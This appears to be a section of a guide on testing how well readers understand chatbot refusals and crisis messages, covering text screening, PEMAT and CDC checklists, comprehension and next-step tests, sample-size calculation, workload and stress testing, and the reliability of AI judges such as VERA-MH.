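Testing a message with readers takes time and money, so it makes sense to fix the obvious faults first. A company could start with checks that need only the text, then use trained raters, and finally test what readers understand and how much effort it takes them. Researchers have used most of these methods on health information and a few on chatbot replies, but nobody appears to have used the whole sequence on refusals or crisis messages.

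### Collecting the messages

A chatbot writes each reply afresh, so a company can't test one refusal and assume the rest are like it. It needs a sample that covers several models, topics and languages, and it should send each request more than once. It should test later turns as well as the start of a conversation, because models sometimes give a helpline number once and never repeat it. For example, four models, ten situations, three languages, three repeats and two points in the conversation would produce 720 replies. The company should also save everything the user sees, including panels, buttons and blank replies.

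Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, show one way to collect longer conversations. They examined VERA-MH, an automated safety test in which AI models play users who may be at risk of suicide and an AI judge rates the chatbot's replies. Three models each played ten invented users with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

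The simulated users were only partly convincing. Clinicians rated the realism of their writing a median of 3 out of 5 and said it was repetitive. The researchers told some simulated users to hint at their thoughts and others to speak openly, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 36.5 percent of the time. None of the simulated users was under 18. A simulated user who writes in tidy sentences can't show how a chatbot responds to "cant do this anymore", so it would be better to start with opening messages that real users have agreed to share.

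### Screening the text

You can learn a good deal about a message from simple counts before anyone rates it. The counts below are for the chatbot's first reply to Rosa and for the shorter version: "I can't tell you that more is safe. Don't take any more. You may have taken a dangerous amount. Call 911 now."

| | First reply | Shorter reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 67 | 22 |
| Where the first instruction begins | 57th word | 9th word |
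| Actions it asks for | Contact emergency services, or call or text 988 | Take no more tablets; call 911 |
| Tells her to take no more tablets | No | Yes |

The person counting needs rules for doubtful cases, such as whether "Call or text 988" is one action or two. The same spreadsheet can include a readability grade, as long as nobody treats it as proof that a message is clear.

A company that rewrites a message should also check that the meaning hasn't changed. Guidroz and colleagues automated this check when they developed their text simplifier. A model split the original into single claims, matched each one to a passage in the new version, and listed anything in the new version that had no source in the original. They weighted each type of error, deducting two points for a missing claim and four for a false addition.

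Those weights reflect the researchers' own judgment about general reading material. For messages about medicines, a company would need to penalize missing exceptions more heavily, and it should have a pharmacist or doctor read the final version.

### Expert checklists

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT). The version for printed materials has 17 items on understandability and 7 on actionability, meaning how easily readers can tell what to do. Raters give each item 1 if they agree and 0 if they disagree, skip items that don't apply, and divide the total by the number of items scored. For example, a leaflet with 12 points on 15 items scores 80 percent.

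Many items drop out for a chat message. Those on headings, short sections and summaries don't apply to texts of one or two paragraphs, and others concern pictures, tables, charts or calculations that a message may not contain. Fifteen items remain for the two replies to Rosa, and a strict rater might score them like this:

| Item (shortened) | First reply | Shorter reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Understandability** | | |
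| The purpose is completely evident | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing distracts from the purpose | 0 | 1 |
| The language is common and everyday | 0 | 1 |
| Any medical terms come with definitions | 0 | 1 |
| The text uses the active voice | 0 | 1 |
| Numbers are clear | 1 | 1 |
| The reader doesn't have to calculate | 1 | 1 |
| Information comes in a logical order | 0 | 1 |
| Visual cues draw attention to key points | 0 | 0 |
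| Visual aids appear wherever they would help | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **20%** | **80%** |
| **Actionability** | | |
| The text identifies at least one action | 1 | 1 |
| It addresses the reader directly | 1 | 1 |
| It breaks actions into explicit steps | 0 | 1 |
| It provides a tool wherever one would help | 0 | 0 |
| Visual aids appear wherever they would help people act | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **40%** | **60%** |

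AHRQ's instructions set no pass mark. *Integrating consumer perspectives into a large-scale health literacy audit*, a paper about a project that trained patients and other members of the public to use PEMAT, counts 70 percent as adequate. By that standard, the shorter reply passes on understandability but fails on actionability. With this rater, no plain text could score above 60 percent on actionability, because two of the five items require a tool or a picture. A button that dials 911 would plausibly count as a tool and raise the score to 80 percent.

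The first reply gets two points for actionability although it never tells Rosa to stop taking tablets. PEMAT also has no item on accuracy, so the shorter reply would score just as well if it gave her the wrong number to call, such as 991.

PEMAT's two scores need to stay separate. When Yang and colleagues applied it to chatbots' answers about childhood illness, the median score was 77 percent for understandability and zero for actionability. An average would have hidden that most answers told parents little or nothing about what to do.

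AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* reports that the tool's developers refined it over four rounds of testing with untrained raters and found good agreement. Agreement may be weaker for chatbot replies. In a study of dental questions, *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, agreement was moderate, at 0.64 for understandability and 0.71 for actionability, where 1 is perfect. The study also notes that raters scored a saved text, not the whole conversation, in which a reader could have asked what a word meant.

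Another checklist is the Clear Communication Index from the CDC, the US public health agency (2014). It has 20 yes-or-no items, takes about 15 minutes, and gives a score out of 100, with 90 needed to pass. Raters check, among other things, whether the material has one main message, puts it first, calls for an action, and uses the audience's own words. A shorter version for brief texts has 13 items. If all 13 apply, a message can fail only one and still pass, since 12 out of 13 is 92 percent and 11 out of 13 is 85 percent.

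The index's emphasis on one main message at the top suits safety messages well, but other items suit them less well. *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the items in the short version, which include explaining the nature of the risk and giving both the risks and the benefits of the recommended behavior. The shorter reply to Rosa does neither, so it would probably fail. Explaining what an overdose does to the liver might earn it a pass but delay the call. The index's standard for order is also lenient in at least one place. One text that its guide presents as a good example gives a number for questions about a relationship before telling people in danger to call 911.

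Liu and colleagues trained their 12 raters for three weeks, but agreement between them still reached only 0.62, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. A company should therefore have at least two people score each message and review their disagreements, because an ambiguous sentence is often the cause. The CDC warns that no set of guidelines can replace testing a message with its intended audience.

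### Asking readers what they understood

In a cloze test, readers fill in words that the tester has removed from a text. The psychologist Wilson Taylor proposed it as a measure of readability in 1953, and it is inexpensive to run and easy to score. It works poorly for short safety messages. If a tester removes every fifth word from the shorter reply, the test has only four gaps. Almost any American could also complete "Call ___ now" without understanding the rest. Readers can fill gaps in stock phrases from habit too, such as "substitute" in "not a substitute for professional medical advice".

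Retelling is more informative. The tester asks people to explain the message in their own words, as if to a friend, and compares each answer with a list of points written in advance. For Rosa's reply, the list might include that she may be in danger, should take no more tablets, and should call 911 now. For a refusal, it should include what the chatbot declined to do. Retelling can also reveal unexpected mistakes, such as the belief that the chatbot has already called an ambulance.

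Retelling is hard to do well online. In their pilot studies, Guidroz and colleagues found that many written answers were too brief to show what people had understood, possibly because paid participants wanted to finish quickly. A company would probably learn more from twenty or thirty spoken interviews than from several hundred typed answers. Speaking is also fairer to people who understand a message but find writing difficult.

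The most useful test of a safety message is to ask readers what they would do next. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Patients Reading Clinical Notes* (2024) describes a version of this test in which women over 40 read medical notes with different amounts of AI help, answered four multiple-choice questions about actions, and separately rated how confident they were about the patient's next steps. Comparing the answers with the confidence ratings can identify people who are confident but wrong.

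A tester could ask Rosa's readers "What would you do first?" before showing any options, because a list that includes "Call 911" gives the answer away. A mock phone would be even better, since it would show whether people dial the right number. Scoring should separate mistakes that lose time, such as calling 988 about the tablets, from those that could be fatal, such as taking two more.

A company testing safety messages should also show participants the full reply, because finding the instruction is part of what a stressed user has to do. In another pilot, by contrast, Guidroz and colleagues switched to shorter passages because they suspected that long texts had turned their comprehension test into a search for the answer.

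Comprehension questions can reveal problems that ratings and recall tests miss. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 150 online workers in the United States read summaries of medical research. They rated the AI-written summaries about as simple, coherent and informative as the human-written ones, and readability formulas scored the AI-written summaries as easier. Results on a recall test did not clearly differ between the two kinds of summary, but participants answered more comprehension questions correctly after reading the human-written ones.

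The study also shows how easily a test can leave out the readers who most need a clear message. Three-quarters of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and only one had not gone to high school. For its stricter analyses, the team kept only answers with completion times in the middle half. This removes people who click through without reading, but also slow readers. A test of safety messages should keep slow readers and recruit through adult literacy classes, disability organizations and migrant groups as well as online panels.

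### How many readers a trial needs

Suppose 60 percent of readers name the right next step after the current message, and a company wants to know whether a new version raises this to 72 percent. It randomly assigns each reader to only one version, because seeing the first would give away the answer to the second.

The company also has to decide how much risk of error to accept. Conventionally, a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (its power) and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of readers for each version is then:

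n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.72. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. The expression in square brackets measures the variation in right and wrong answers, and the last term is the square of the difference the company wants to detect.

n = 2.8² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.28) ÷ 0.12²

n = 7.84 × 0.4416 ÷ 0.0144 ≈ 240

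The trial therefore needs about 240 readers per version, or 480 in all. It should recruit more, because some people will drop out or skip questions. Guo and colleagues discarded 23 percent of their responses for missing data. At that rate, the trial would need to recruit about 315 readers per version.

The number of readers a test needs depends heavily on the size of the difference it has to detect. Detecting a rise in comprehension from 60 to 80 percent would take only about 80 readers per version, while a rise from 60 to 64 percent, close to the average gain in Guidroz and colleagues' study, would take about 2,300. Small interview studies can find serious faults in a message but can't show that one decent version is slightly better than another.

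An overall result also can't establish that the new version helps weak readers. If they make up a quarter of the sample, each version has only about 60 of them, and the trial could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 22 points in this group. A company that cares about these readers should recruit about 240 of them per version. Even if the trial succeeds, 28 percent of all readers will still name the wrong step.

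### Measuring effort

People can answer questions about two messages equally well even if one takes much more effort to understand. The usual questionnaire for measuring this workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The simplest way to score it is to average the six ratings, so ratings of 70, 5, 80, 45, 60 and 70 out of 100 give a score of 55.

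The separate scales are more useful than the average, because the average includes physical demand, which is almost irrelevant to reading. High frustration with low mental demand might mean that a refusal was easy to read but annoying. Guidroz and colleagues instead used a single question. That is sensible when people are tired or read poorly, since six more scales are themselves a reading task, but it can't separate effort from frustration. On either version, someone who gave up early may also give a low score.

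Reading time doesn't depend on people's opinions, and Gruteke Klein and colleagues note that total reading time can be measured without an eye tracker. They showed nearly half of their participants a question before each passage, so these participants read in search of an answer. That is closer to Rosa's situation than ordinary reading is.

For a short message, however, the differences in reading time may be too small to measure well. Native speakers in that study saved 12 milliseconds per word, which would come to less than a second over the 67 words of Rosa's first reply. A glance away from the screen would hide that difference. Only 42 percent of native speakers read the simplified news clearly faster, compared with 69 percent of second-language readers. The time between the message appearing and the user taking the correct action would be a better measure, because it includes hesitation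 and rereading, and skipping the text doesn't in itself produce a better result.

### Testing under stress

A calm volunteer may understand a safety message that a frightened person can't, but it would be wrong to frighten volunteers with a fake overdose. Researchers can use milder methods, though each reproduces only part of a crisis.

A time limit is the simplest method. An average adult reads about four words a second, so someone with ten seconds would finish the shorter reply but read only about 40 words of the first one, stopping well before its instruction. A second task, such as remembering a six-digit number while reading and repeating it afterward, takes up working memory directly. Like a time limit, this task doesn't produce fear, but it involves little distress and could show whether readers begin to confuse 911 with 988.

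The staged job interview described in the section on acute stress causes anxiety but relies on some deception, so an ethics committee should review the plan and the researchers should explain the deception afterward. Participants need to know beforehand that the study involves stress and messages about overdose or suicide, and they must be able to stop without losing their payment. The researchers should have a clinician available, screen out people who are currently at risk, and make clear that the messages are examples, not advice about anyone's own medicines.

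A trial could test whether clearer wording helps stressed readers more than calm ones by giving each version to both kinds of reader. If the extra benefit under stress were 12 points, this trial would need about 1,900 people in four groups, compared with 480 for a trial that only compares the versions. Most companies would do better to test everyone under mild time pressure and leave the question of extra benefit to researchers.

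People who have been through a crisis can, as paid advisers, say what they would have skipped, which phrases sounded like blame, and what they feared would happen if they called. VERA-MH's developers sought comments on their scoring guide from people with experience of suicidal thoughts, among others. Advisers should be able to choose which material they read. Even the clinicians who rated VERA-MH's simulated conversations had access to mental health support while they worked.

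Researchers should not run comprehension experiments on people in danger. A quiz would delay help, and random assignment could give someone a message the researchers already suspect is worse. The Koko trial described in the section on crisis messages did randomize people who seemed to be in crisis, but everyone got the referral and some got extra encouragement to use it. That trial does not justify testing doubtful wording on live users, and any trial like it needs clinical supervision and a good reason to expect benefit.

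### What VERA-MH measures

Tests with people can't cover every reply a chatbot writes, so companies use models as judges. VERA-MH has unusually thorough evidence on how well its judge agrees with people. It scores whether the chatbot detects possible suicide risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and keeps within the limits of an AI system. For each of these five criteria that applies to the conversation, raters use the worst fault to choose between best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to do harm, and high potential for harm.

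Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of the 90 conversations. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The GPT-4o judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well, at 0.81, and three other judges' agreement with that view was between 0.77 and 0.82.

The judges were less reliable at finding the worst replies. The clinicians' majority rating was high potential for harm 106 times, and the judges missed between 16 and 24 of these. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. Their most common disagreement was between best practice and high potential for harm, partly because a single item can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

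All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had trained together, so outside clinicians might agree less. An earlier trial with 15 clinicians, in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), found relatively low agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026) partly credits the later improvement to narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. Those changes are a legitimate way to make ratings consistent, but consistent ratings don't show that the questions cover everything a user needs.

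The scoring gives little weight to understandability. A chatbot loses marks if it gives resources in an "overwhelming, nondigestible, or poorly targeted way" or if its replies are full of jargon. Both faults are rated as suboptimal with low potential for harm, while leaving out crisis resources is rated as having high potential for harm. Yet someone who can't find or understand the crisis number in a reply is in much the same position as someone who was never given it. No readers took part in the validation, so the agreement figures don't show whether a person at risk would have understood the replies.

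### Can a model predict what people understand?

The evidence that a model can stand in for human readers is weak. Cachola and colleagues found that model judges matched people's readability ratings better than formulas did. But those ratings were opinions, and Guo and colleagues' results show that opinions can fail to reflect differences in comprehension.

Guo and colleagues also tested ten automatic measures against readers' answers. Only QAEval, which checks whether software can answer questions from the summary, clearly predicted comprehension, though two measures of coherence came close. The QAEval result gives some support to having a model answer questions about a message, but the link with comprehension was small. Readers' own ratings predicted their scores about as well as QAEval did, so they have some value, even though they didn't separate the human summaries from the AI ones.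 None of the ten measures involved asking a current model directly how well people would understand the text.

AI judges may also favor the style of AI writing. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) had six open models rate abstracts published at a large AI conference between 1987 and 2024. The ratings rose sharply after 2022, when AI writing tools became common, but readability formulas showed a long decline. The paper concludes that judges respond to surface fluency and that nobody should rely on a single judge. It didn't test readers, so it can't rule out that the recent abstracts are clearer. But since AI models write most safety messages, a bias toward fluent AI prose would be a serious flaw in a judge.

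Surprisal, a measure of how unexpected text is, was the best predictor of reading ease in Gruteke Klein and colleagues' study, but it has a related weakness. Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) point out in *Glitter* that some texts are highly predictable to a language model but incomprehensible to people. They study administrative documents, but a standard legal disclaimer in a chatbot reply could have the same problem.

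Testers could also have a model pretend to be a reader with little education. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's answers about hospital discharge summaries with those of 96 people. On factual questions, GPT-4 matched readers with more education 88 percent of the time and those with less education 72 percent. These figures appear to come from only 32 comparisons each, so the gap is about five answers. When the researchers described the patient by how often they visited a doctor, GPT-4's answers matched less than half the time.

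Models newer than GPT-4 may imitate people better, but their greater ability could also make them worse at it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that language models now predict words too well to resemble human readers, partly because their memory may far exceed ours. A model playing Rosa won't forget which number was for the tablets unless it predicts that she would. No published study appears to have tested whether a model judge or a simulated reader can predict how well people understand a refusal or a crisis message.

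### Choosing among the methods

*Evaluating Online and Offline Health Information* describes three steps in using a health text: reading to the end, understanding it and responding to it. Most of the methods give evidence about only one or two of these steps.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text screen | Where the instruction is and how much surrounds it | Whether anyone reads that far |
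| PEMAT or the CDC index | Whether raters find known faults | Whether the intended readers understand, or whether the advice is right |
| Cloze test | Whether readers can predict the missing words | Whether they know what to do |
| Retelling | What people think the message means | How common a mistake is, if the sample is small |
| Next-step task | How many readers choose the right action | Whether they would take it in real danger |
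| NASA-TLX | How demanding the task felt | Whether people understood |
| Reading time | How long people spent on the text | Whether a fast reader found it easy or skipped it |
| Model judge | How thousands of replies compare on a fixed set of criteria | Whether a person would understand them |

When the methods disagree, the company should usually rely on the next-step task. If a message scores 95 on the CDC index but a third of readers would still take another tablet, the company should rewrite it.

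Fixed text, such as a crisis panel, can go through every stage before release, which is a small effort for words that millions of people may see. For live replies, a company could instead test a few hundred with readers and then check whether a model judge ranks them in the same order as the reader results. If it does, the judge could reasonably screen the rest, as long as the company repeats the reader tests whenever it changes the model.
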